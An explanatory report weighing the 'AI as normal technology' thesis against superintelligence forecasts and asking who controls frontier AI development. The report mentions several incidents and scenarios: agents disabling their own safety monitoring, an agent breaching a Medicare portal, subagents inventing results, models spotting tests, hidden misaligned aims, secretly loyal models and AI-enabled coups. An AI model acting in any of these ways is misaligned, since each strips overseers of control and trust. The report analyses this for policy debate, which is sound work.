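# AI as a normal technology and the concentration of control over AI development

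## Two views of AI and why control over it is disputed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and people disagree about whether this concentration is a problem. Some researchers regard AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, and fear that those who treat it as an exceptional danger will leave too few people in control of it. Others expect AI to be unlike any earlier technology and think it may escape human control, but they disagree about whether it would be safer for a few actors or many to control it.

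### How a frontier model comes about

Training a frontier model requires specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production of the most advanced ones, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings with the electricity and cooling to run them. Some AI developers own their data centers, while others rent capacity, mostly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three companies have roughly two-thirds of that market, according to Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*. The computing power used to train and run models is usually called compute.

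Developers next collect and clean text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has a number, called a weight, for its strength. In pre-training, the first stage, a text model works through billions or trillions of examples and predicts what comes next in each. When a prediction is inaccurate, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then takes less compute but a lot of human labour. Developers show the model good examples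 of a task and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. They then build a product around the model, with filters, web access and other tools.

Release matters most for control, because whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. A company that keeps its weights private can sell access over the internet, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model later. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, making the model open-weight, it cannot recall the model, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. A developer may also release nothing and use the model only inside the company. Even when a model's weights are private, other developers can reproduce some of its abilities by training a weaker model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

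Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead AI development as of December 2026. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail by some months, a delay which this report calls the frontier lag. Behind the frontier there are far more models than anyone can supervise. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* puts the number of models, agents and applications in the millions and argues that rules for a handful of laboratories cannot reach them. The dispute over whether few or many should control AI is therefore mostly about the frontier, where control is still possible.

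### The two views

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, named the first view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A normal technology in their sense can transform the world, as electricity did, but it spreads gradually and stays under human control through ordinary institutions. They distinguish three stages, which are the invention of new methods, the building of products, and diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A firm has to learn what a new tool does badly, reorganise work around it and satisfy regulators, so the large economic effects take decades even if the models improve fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that AI that improves its own design would not change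 this, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI itself. They expect people to stay in charge and to spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI. They think the idea of superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent. They present all this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and also recommend treating AI as a tool that we can and should keep under control.

The rival view is that AI may become a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at virtually all mental work, and that humans may then lose control of it. On this view, once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can build better systems, which do the research faster still, and this loop would produce an intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027* expect the loop to begin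 within 2 to 10 years. Humans may lose control because alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, is an unsolved problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a clever enough system with the wrong aims might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to, in which case testing would not reveal the failure in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet escape control but were improving in the relevant abilities. But in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that humanity may lose control of it, as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*.

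The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk from November 2025, members of both agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if anyone develops and deploys such systems within a decade, the world will not be normal at all. They disagree about whether that will happen, and whether improvement inside a laboratory could bring it about without slow feedback from the real world.

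### Four combinations of answers

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats "is AI normal?" as the fundamental question. Answering it does not settle who should control AI, because someone who answers either yes or no could favour control by a few or by many.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that AI is a normal technology and that many parties should control it, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Naam compares AI to the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, and rejects the comparison to nuclear weapons. He thinks the greatest risk is that power over AI becomes concentrated. He prefers several competing companies with private weights to a single one, and also wants open-weight models, partly so that defenders everywhere have the tools to secure their own systems. He says he would change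 his mind if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on us, but also that it would be "terrible for there to be a monopoly or oligopoly on AI". His team's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree to forbid intelligence explosions, verify each other's compliance, and make developers publish their research. Other companies and countries would then catch up, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Each country would regulate its own companies, so there would be no single world regulator, but governments would have a great deal of power over what those companies may do. His team puts the chance of anything like this plan happening at 5 to 20%.

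Critics such as Naam have in mind the view that AI is not normal and that few should control it. In its plainest form, a small set of tightly controlled developers would hold the dangerous models and nobody else would have them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something close to this. Nobody would be allowed to build a superintelligence for now, and inspectors would track down existing AI chips to enforce the ban. The reasoning is that defence may win in the long run but still come too late, and that superintelligence would very likely yield at least one new technology too dangerous to defend against. Under this agreement, few people would decide whether anyone may build a superintelligence, which is a different kind of concentration from having few builders, although "few should control it" can describe both.

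The remaining view, that AI is normal and few should control it, has no clear advocate. One could easily argue that if AI is one more utility, a handful of large, well-regulated suppliers might be tolerable, as with electricity grids. Ali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, comes closest to this view. He accepts that AI is normal and compares the big cloud companies to the railroads, which controlled 90% of coal transport before states and Congress regulated their prices. But he wants rules against discrimination between customers and would split the companies up if necessary, so he isn't arguing for control by a few companies. His comparison does show that ownership of a normal technology can be very concentrated.

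### Why the two questions make one dispute

Even if the questions are separate, people argue about them together because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, fear of superintelligence leads to policies that concentrate power. In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan writes that many proposed defenses against superintelligence require "a concentration of both corporate and government power" and make society less able to withstand harm.

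The main defense they have in mind is nonproliferation, which means reducing danger by limiting who can obtain a capability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that export controls on chips delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, because open-weight models are not far behind the most advanced ones. A government serious about keeping a capability away from criminals would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to private ones, and it would need a licensing system to do either. Stronger models and later technologies would require further restrictions, until officials had permanent authority over what citizens and companies may build and publish. If one technical advance made models cheap to train, the restrictions would suddenly stop working. Kapoor and Narayanan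 would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whoever causes it. This includes finding and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Many separate organizations can do such work, and they do it better if they have good AI themselves.

Other writers fear concentrated power just as much but expect AI itself to cause it. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that leaders of large projects currently depend on the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon has about 1.5 million workers. If AI does the work, a small group can act without such people's consent. It might even carry out an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power that relies on AI in place of human supporters. An intelligence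 explosion would increase the danger, since the first developer to have one could pull far ahead of everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which almost all global power ends up with a single country, company or person. On this view, power will become concentrated unless someone acts to prevent it.

The two sides largely agree that concentrated power is harmful but disagree about what would cause it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, no group will get a vast AI workforce long before others have adapted, and drastic controls would concentrate power to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. If they are wrong, leaving out those controls may let the first group with such a workforce control the future. 80,000 Hours, which worries about concentrated power, acknowledges that a sole developer would feel no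 pressure from rivals to skimp on safety, and that government oversight that blocks a power grab by a company could make one by officials easier.

The dispute is also about motives. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the technology leaders building it can keep humanity safe. This objection is a good reason to be wary when those leaders ask for special authority, but it gives little reason to reject the forecast, which could be true even if it benefits them.

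### The order in which to take the questions

The first question to ask is whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, because the answer affects how much time there is and which harms are credible. The answer may be different for AI's economic effects than for its risks. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson accepts their view of jobs and growth but rejects their view of the risks, and they concede that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt a technology. The question does not have to be settled before considering who should control AI, since Naam and Kokotajlo answer it in opposite ways and both want control spread among many parties.

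Concentrated control must be defined and measured before it makes sense to compare the harm that a small group in control could do with the harm that many groups could do. A count of companies would miss a case where two officials can overrule all of them, or where one executive decides for a whole firm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a sensible starting point for the comparison. It says that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

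Remedies should be considered after the harms have been compared. Most remedies aim to disperse control by increasing the number of independent people or bodies with a real say over frontier AI. But a licensing office or international inspectorate set up for safety can concentrate control instead, and we can't tell whether that trade-off is worthwhile without first comparing the harms. The last question is how much dispersal is enough, for instance whether going from three leading developers to six would count as success if the same two governments could still stop them all.

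## Testing whether AI behaves like a normal technology

### What the thesis claims

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Anyone can check the description now, but checking the whole prediction will take decades. The prescription is to treat AI as a tool and avoid drastic policies. It could be bad advice even if the prediction is probably right, because it depends partly on how much harm would result if the prediction were wrong.

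The prediction rests on the stages of invention, innovation (the building of products) and diffusion. In legal research these would be a new language model, a better research tool built on it, and law firms' use of that tool en masse, according to a review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work. The essay also separates adoption, one person's or firm's decision to use a product, from the wider social process of diffusion. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan gives each stage a measure and at least one speed limit:

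| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A new language model | Researchers crowd into the same few approaches | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | A capable model is still far from a reliable product | Studies of how much a tool helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | People need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous | Surveys |
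| Later diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

Narayanan's historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came only after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan also thinks that adoption limits innovation. He argues that models have already learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to start using them. Self-driving cars took decades to improve in this way.

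The essay also distinguishes intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but they have far more power because their tools and institutions are better. A brilliant AI system might likewise achieve little without money, equipment or legal permission. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many such limits "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. The words "should be" matter because somebody has to keep those limits in place.

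Narayanan also doubts that superhuman ability would help much with most work. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess, where human players are limited by how much they can calculate and computers easily beat them. There may be little room to write much better than the best writers, and medical researchers are limited mostly by a lack of knowledge that only experiments can provide.

The guide calls the core of the thesis "a very weak claim", since it amounts to little more than the idea that AI has to pass through many steps before it affects society. Almost any news about AI is compatible with that, so a test has to use the thesis's more specific predictions: economic effects will come slowly, AI will struggle with long and messy work, faster AI research won't produce an intelligence explosion, and people will stay in control of the systems they deploy.

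### Adoption is fast, and economic effects are slower

In Narayanan's early figures, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of the time in those hours. Spending on AI has risen sharply since then. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, which may be very different from how much more they produce with it.

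AI has spread furthest in software. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview for Persuasion that AI now writes most code, but that the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He explains this by saying that writing and fixing code is only about a third of the job. Another third is deciding what to build, and the rest is checking the code, fitting it into a customer's systems and being accountable for it. If AI cut the time spent writing and fixing code to nothing and the rest stayed the same, an engineer would produce only 50% more. In practice, Narayanan says, the other two parts have expanded to fill the time.

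Mounk objected that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and let it do much of the deciding and checking as well. Narayanan called this a key disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a bigger transformation. A few years of job statistics can't resolve it, because nearly all the firms they cover were built around human workers.

It is hard to measure how much AI helps even one programmer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but that trial involved only sixteen developers (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but considers its data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused probably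 gain more from AI than those who took part, so the data likely understate its benefit. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, *Featured Research*). But METR warns that people struggle to answer such quantitative questions accurately.

Scientists' gains from AI already seem to be limited by how fast they can test ideas. For *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. A backlog could grow if AI speeds up generating ideas more than testing them. These figures are self-reported and Google sells AI, though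 it would have little reason to invent a growing backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest problem ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect all this, but so would many of their critics. *AI 2027* also predicts that AI will look normal until "strong AGI" arrives, so modest economic effects in 2026 don't count against that forecast. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the labour-market data cover only two years of a process that has historically taken decades.

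### Reliability on long and messy tasks

METR measures the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human would need. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, managed tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A model that fails half the time needs close supervision, so the 80% figure is a better guide to whether a firm could rely on it.

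The gap may not last. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the 50% figure has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every 7 months. If the 80% figure grew as fast as the 50% figure has recently, it would reach Opus 4.5's 50% figure in about a year. Such growth is doubtful, because Opus 4.5's 80% figure was no higher than those of older models.

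Automatic scoring also overstates AI's abilities. In March 2026, METR asked software project maintainers to judge code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, according to METR's *Notes*.

Narayanan and Kapoor helped test AI on a much messier task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it learned from. The team gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra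 money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

Both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault themselves, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their initial ideas also resembled those of the human authors, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent on the persona question had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours trying three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having got some positive results from one of them. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. An AI reviewer rejected its drafts ten times,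 and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the set-up had caused the failures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports much the same failures, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. But the study covered only two research questions, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and the instructions gave an agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing. The experiments still show fairly convincingly that agents in mid-2026 could not run a research project alone. They can't show how long that will remain true, and Anthropic had released the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 by September.

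### AI that speeds up AI research

Critics object that AI research can bypass the speed limits. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and colleagues made this case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project. A laboratory doesn't have to persuade customers, satisfy regulators or wait for an industry to reorganise before using its models to write code and run experiments on its own chips. It could be several generations of models ahead by the time the rest of the economy has adapted to an earlier one.

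The best evidence on this comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. Anthropic invited the researchers, but METR does not accept payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on compute and algorithms, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised its researchers. METR relied partly on an index of benchmark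 scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, so the doubling could be partly an illusion. Some of the acceleration could also come from a change in training methods. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that progress in capabilities had sped up on three of four measures, and that on those three, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, improved two to three times faster than others. METR thinks that causes besides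 AI assistance mattered a lot in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help others go faster. However, METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration, so the secrecy does not obviously favour the sceptics.

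In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards this as very weak evidence. Even if it were true of some of their work, the company as a whole might only double its pace. If AI made 55% of research work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the pace beyond about 2.2 times, because the other 45% would take as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor use this principle, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that research may stay slow even if AI does parts of it extremely fast.

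The argument depends on how much of the work AI can't do. If AI could do 90% of it 12 times faster, research as a whole would speed up 5.7 times. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it deserves some suspicion, but the increase counts against the thesis. METR found that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, with "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, including in data, which casts some doubt on the idea that models must now wait to learn from use. But METR isn't confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

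Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining work may be the hardest part. But they say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a number that a computer can check. If improving such numbers is enough, their agents' poor judgement might not slow a laboratory down much.

Public data on the pace of discovery are mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked discoveries up to August. Reports of security flaws rose steeply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat. But METR saw no clear acceleration in seven series on making algorithms more efficient, which is odd, because that work resembles what AI laboratories do. One series tracks a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another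 tracks the chess program Stockfish, which has kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. METR suggests that laboratories may be keeping their own discoveries secret.

Then, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Nobody had to build a product, retrain staff or change a law, so AI can evidently reach a major discovery without any diffusion, at least where a computer can check the answer.

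In Narayanan's terms, proving a theorem is rather like chess, because the rules are complete. AI research is only partly like that. A computer can test whether a new method trains a model faster, but not whether a research question is worth asking. The proof is therefore compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw. But the proof makes it risky to base the thesis on the idea that AI lacks creativity.

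Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this and still say that a better model in a laboratory doesn't transform an economy. They are probably right, since the proof has not made any factory more productive. Their reply is weaker against the fear that a laboratory's own systems, or the few people who control them, could do great harm even if no one else adopted AI.

### Control of systems in use

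Narayanan says the shift towards directing and checking AI is already happening in software. AI agents can also check other agents' work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case.

But AI agents also caused several serious security incidents in 2026, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions as background to calls for a slowdown. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI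 agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two other cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

Accidents alone don't refute the thesis. Cars and aircraft have accidents too, and *AI as Normal Technology* discusses accidents at length. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and people did regain control. But some of the trouble fits the thesis badly because of where it happened. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites while the company was testing it or using it internally. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal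 evaluations. "Deployment" could be defined broadly enough to include a test with internet access, but then regulators couldn't wait to act until a product goes on sale.

Testing may also be losing some of its value. In November 2026, METR published work in which AI investigators examined 19 tests of models' alignment and 36 tests of their capabilities. METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something about the situation looks fake. A model that detects a safety test might behave well in it and badly elsewhere. Ordinary regulation relies heavily on testing products before and after they go on sale, which works less well if a product behaves differently when tested.

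The evidence about harm from people who misuse AI is somewhat more encouraging. METR's study of discoveries cites figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. The number of known software flaws grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to be exploiting grew by only 10%. Perhaps attackers also need time to turn a discovery into something useful. But exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so VulnCheck thinks it is too early to tell.

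### Whether "normal" is the right word

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, accepts that benchmarks can exaggerate usefulness and that organisations change slowly, but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using such points to play down AI's impact. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan answered this kind of criticism by comparing AI to electricity and the industrial revolutions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but say it would not have signalled their opposition to the superintelligence view. They also argue that social effects are harder to foresee than technical ones. They write that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded.

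Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, makes the opposite objection. In her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* on November 23, 2026, she argued that calling AI normal portrays it as the next step in inevitable progress, so people argue about how to adapt to it and forget that they could refuse it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America while engineers presented it as neutral progress.

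Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the idea that technology determines its own future, and Narayanan told Mounk that people have "a lot of collective agency" over how AI changes work and democracy. So the two sides agree that AI's course is not inevitable, but they differ over what people should do with that freedom. In his slides, Narayanan recommends promoting diffusion, whereas Watters wants people to be able to say no. Her claim that AI still doesn't work as advertised is weaker, because she made it three days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But she is right that calling AI "normal" can hide the question of who has the power to decide what gets built and who has to live with it.

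### Which parts of the thesis hold

The thesis holds up well as a description of how AI enters the wider economy. People took up AI quickly, but they are still working out how to reorganise around it. Where AI has sped up the production of ideas or code, the delay has moved to testing and checking. There is little evidence that mass unemployment will arrive next year.

There is much stronger evidence against the claim that AI improving AI would change little. METR estimates that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks doubled, without a matching rise in the growth of compute. This happened inside a single company, where most of the speed limits in Narayanan's table don't apply. METR's estimate may be too high, and a doubling is not yet an intelligence explosion. The claim about control also looks weaker than it did in 2025, mainly because some agents got around their restrictions before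 they were sold to any customer.

Neither side has been proved right about the next few years, but some results would strengthen one side's case. If new agents passed the kind of test that Kirgis and colleagues devised, the best evidence for a lasting bottleneck in AI research would be gone. If Anthropic's models came to lead most of its research and progress stayed at about twice the old rate, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks would look much stronger. People can act on the prescription before either result is known, because they can prepare for a fast and dangerous technology even if they think a slow one is more likely.

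## Deciding what counts as concentrated control

People disagree about whether control over AI is already concentrated, often because they count different things. Some count the handful of companies that can build a frontier model, while others count the enormous number of people who give these models daily instructions. We can't tell from either count who could shut a model down or secretly change it.

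### Developing, providing and directing AI

In 2024 the researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he had stopped asking whether AI takeoff, a period of very rapid progress, would be fast or slow. He preferred to ask how concentrated it would be, on a scale from one organisation in one country to many organisations in many countries. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreed that this matters but added that "concentrated" can mean three different things.

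Control over AI can be concentrated along three dimensions. The first is development, meaning who creates the most advanced models. The second is provision, meaning who runs the models on their servers and offers them to users. If a single developer licensed its model to hundreds of hosting companies, development would be concentrated but provision would not. The third is direction, meaning who tells the systems what to do. At one extreme, the US president might direct every major AI system, and at the other, billions of people might each rent a system for their own purposes. Barnett calls this dimension "control", but "direction" is clearer because someone can give a model tasks without having any say over whether it continues to exist.

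Barnett argues that each dimension can vary independently of the others. In 2024 he thought development was becoming concentrated, provision probably was too, and direction was spread among many users. He thinks the distinction matters most for the fear that all powerful AI systems will act as one agent and seize control of the world, which would require concentrated direction. He thinks the systems are less likely to share a single goal if users give them different tasks and fine-tune them (train them further) for different aims, even when only a few companies build the models.

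Even when many people use AI for different purposes, their systems may not serve different aims, because many of them may be copies of the same model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a developer might build a model that is secretly loyal to one person. If the developer had designed that loyalty to survive fine-tuning, customers could adapt the model in many ways and their systems would still share it. Nobody has shown that a developer could do this reliably with an advanced model.

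### Whether the developer can cut off everyone else

A commenter on *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* objected that the dimensions form a chain, since users can direct a model only if somebody gives them access to it. If a few companies hold the weights or the hardware, they can easily end that access, and the commenter expected them to do so during a takeoff. If development and provision were both spread among many parties, direction would have to be spread among many too.

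Barnett answered with the example of Amazon, which rents out servers. Amazon has the final say over what happens to them, but it needs the rent, so it can't keep them all for itself and mostly lets customers run what they like. Contracts and laws could give AI users firmer protection, just as a bank holds its customers' accounts but can't spend their money as it pleases. Barnett added that the AI systems might resist if a company broke its obligations to its users.

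Barnett also concedes that if OpenAI could seize practical control of all the AI systems it hosts without losing enough customers to hurt its business, that would show people had been mistaken about who was in control. He doesn't think it would show that his categories were wrong. He says much the same about a government that could have nationalised AI at any time.

This preserves the categories but concedes most of the commenter's point. If direction is dispersed only as long as those higher up would lose too much by taking it back, we have to know how much they would lose before we can say who directs AI. That loss may also change. A company that earns its money by selling access has a strong reason to keep selling it. If its models became good enough at research, it might gain more by using its chips for its own projects, and customers would lose their leverage during the kind of takeoff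 the commenter had in mind. The investor Martin Casado predicted in April 2026 that only the creators of the most powerful models would soon have access to them, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. Casado isn't neutral, since he sits on the board of Cursor, which both buys from Anthropic and competes with it.

The other half of the commenter's claim is too strong. Even with a hundred developers and a thousand hosting companies, one government might be able to give orders to all of them.

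### The degraded answers of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use, but came with more safeguards. When a user asked about hacking or certain kinds of biology, Fable openly passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. But when a user asked about building frontier language models, Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user.

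*10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording of this policy, which Anthropic has since removed. The policy covered work such as designing AI chips or writing the software for pre-training. Its methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran. Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

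Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, attributes the policy to the company's worry about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Critics saw a different motive. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so its lead would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy made it look more plausible that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

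Anthropic apologised the next day and changed the safeguard so that Fable would visibly hand such requests to Opus 4.8. According to the statement in Willison's *11th June 2026* (2026), the company had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, and making it robust would have taken longer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* makes clear that the restriction itself remained.

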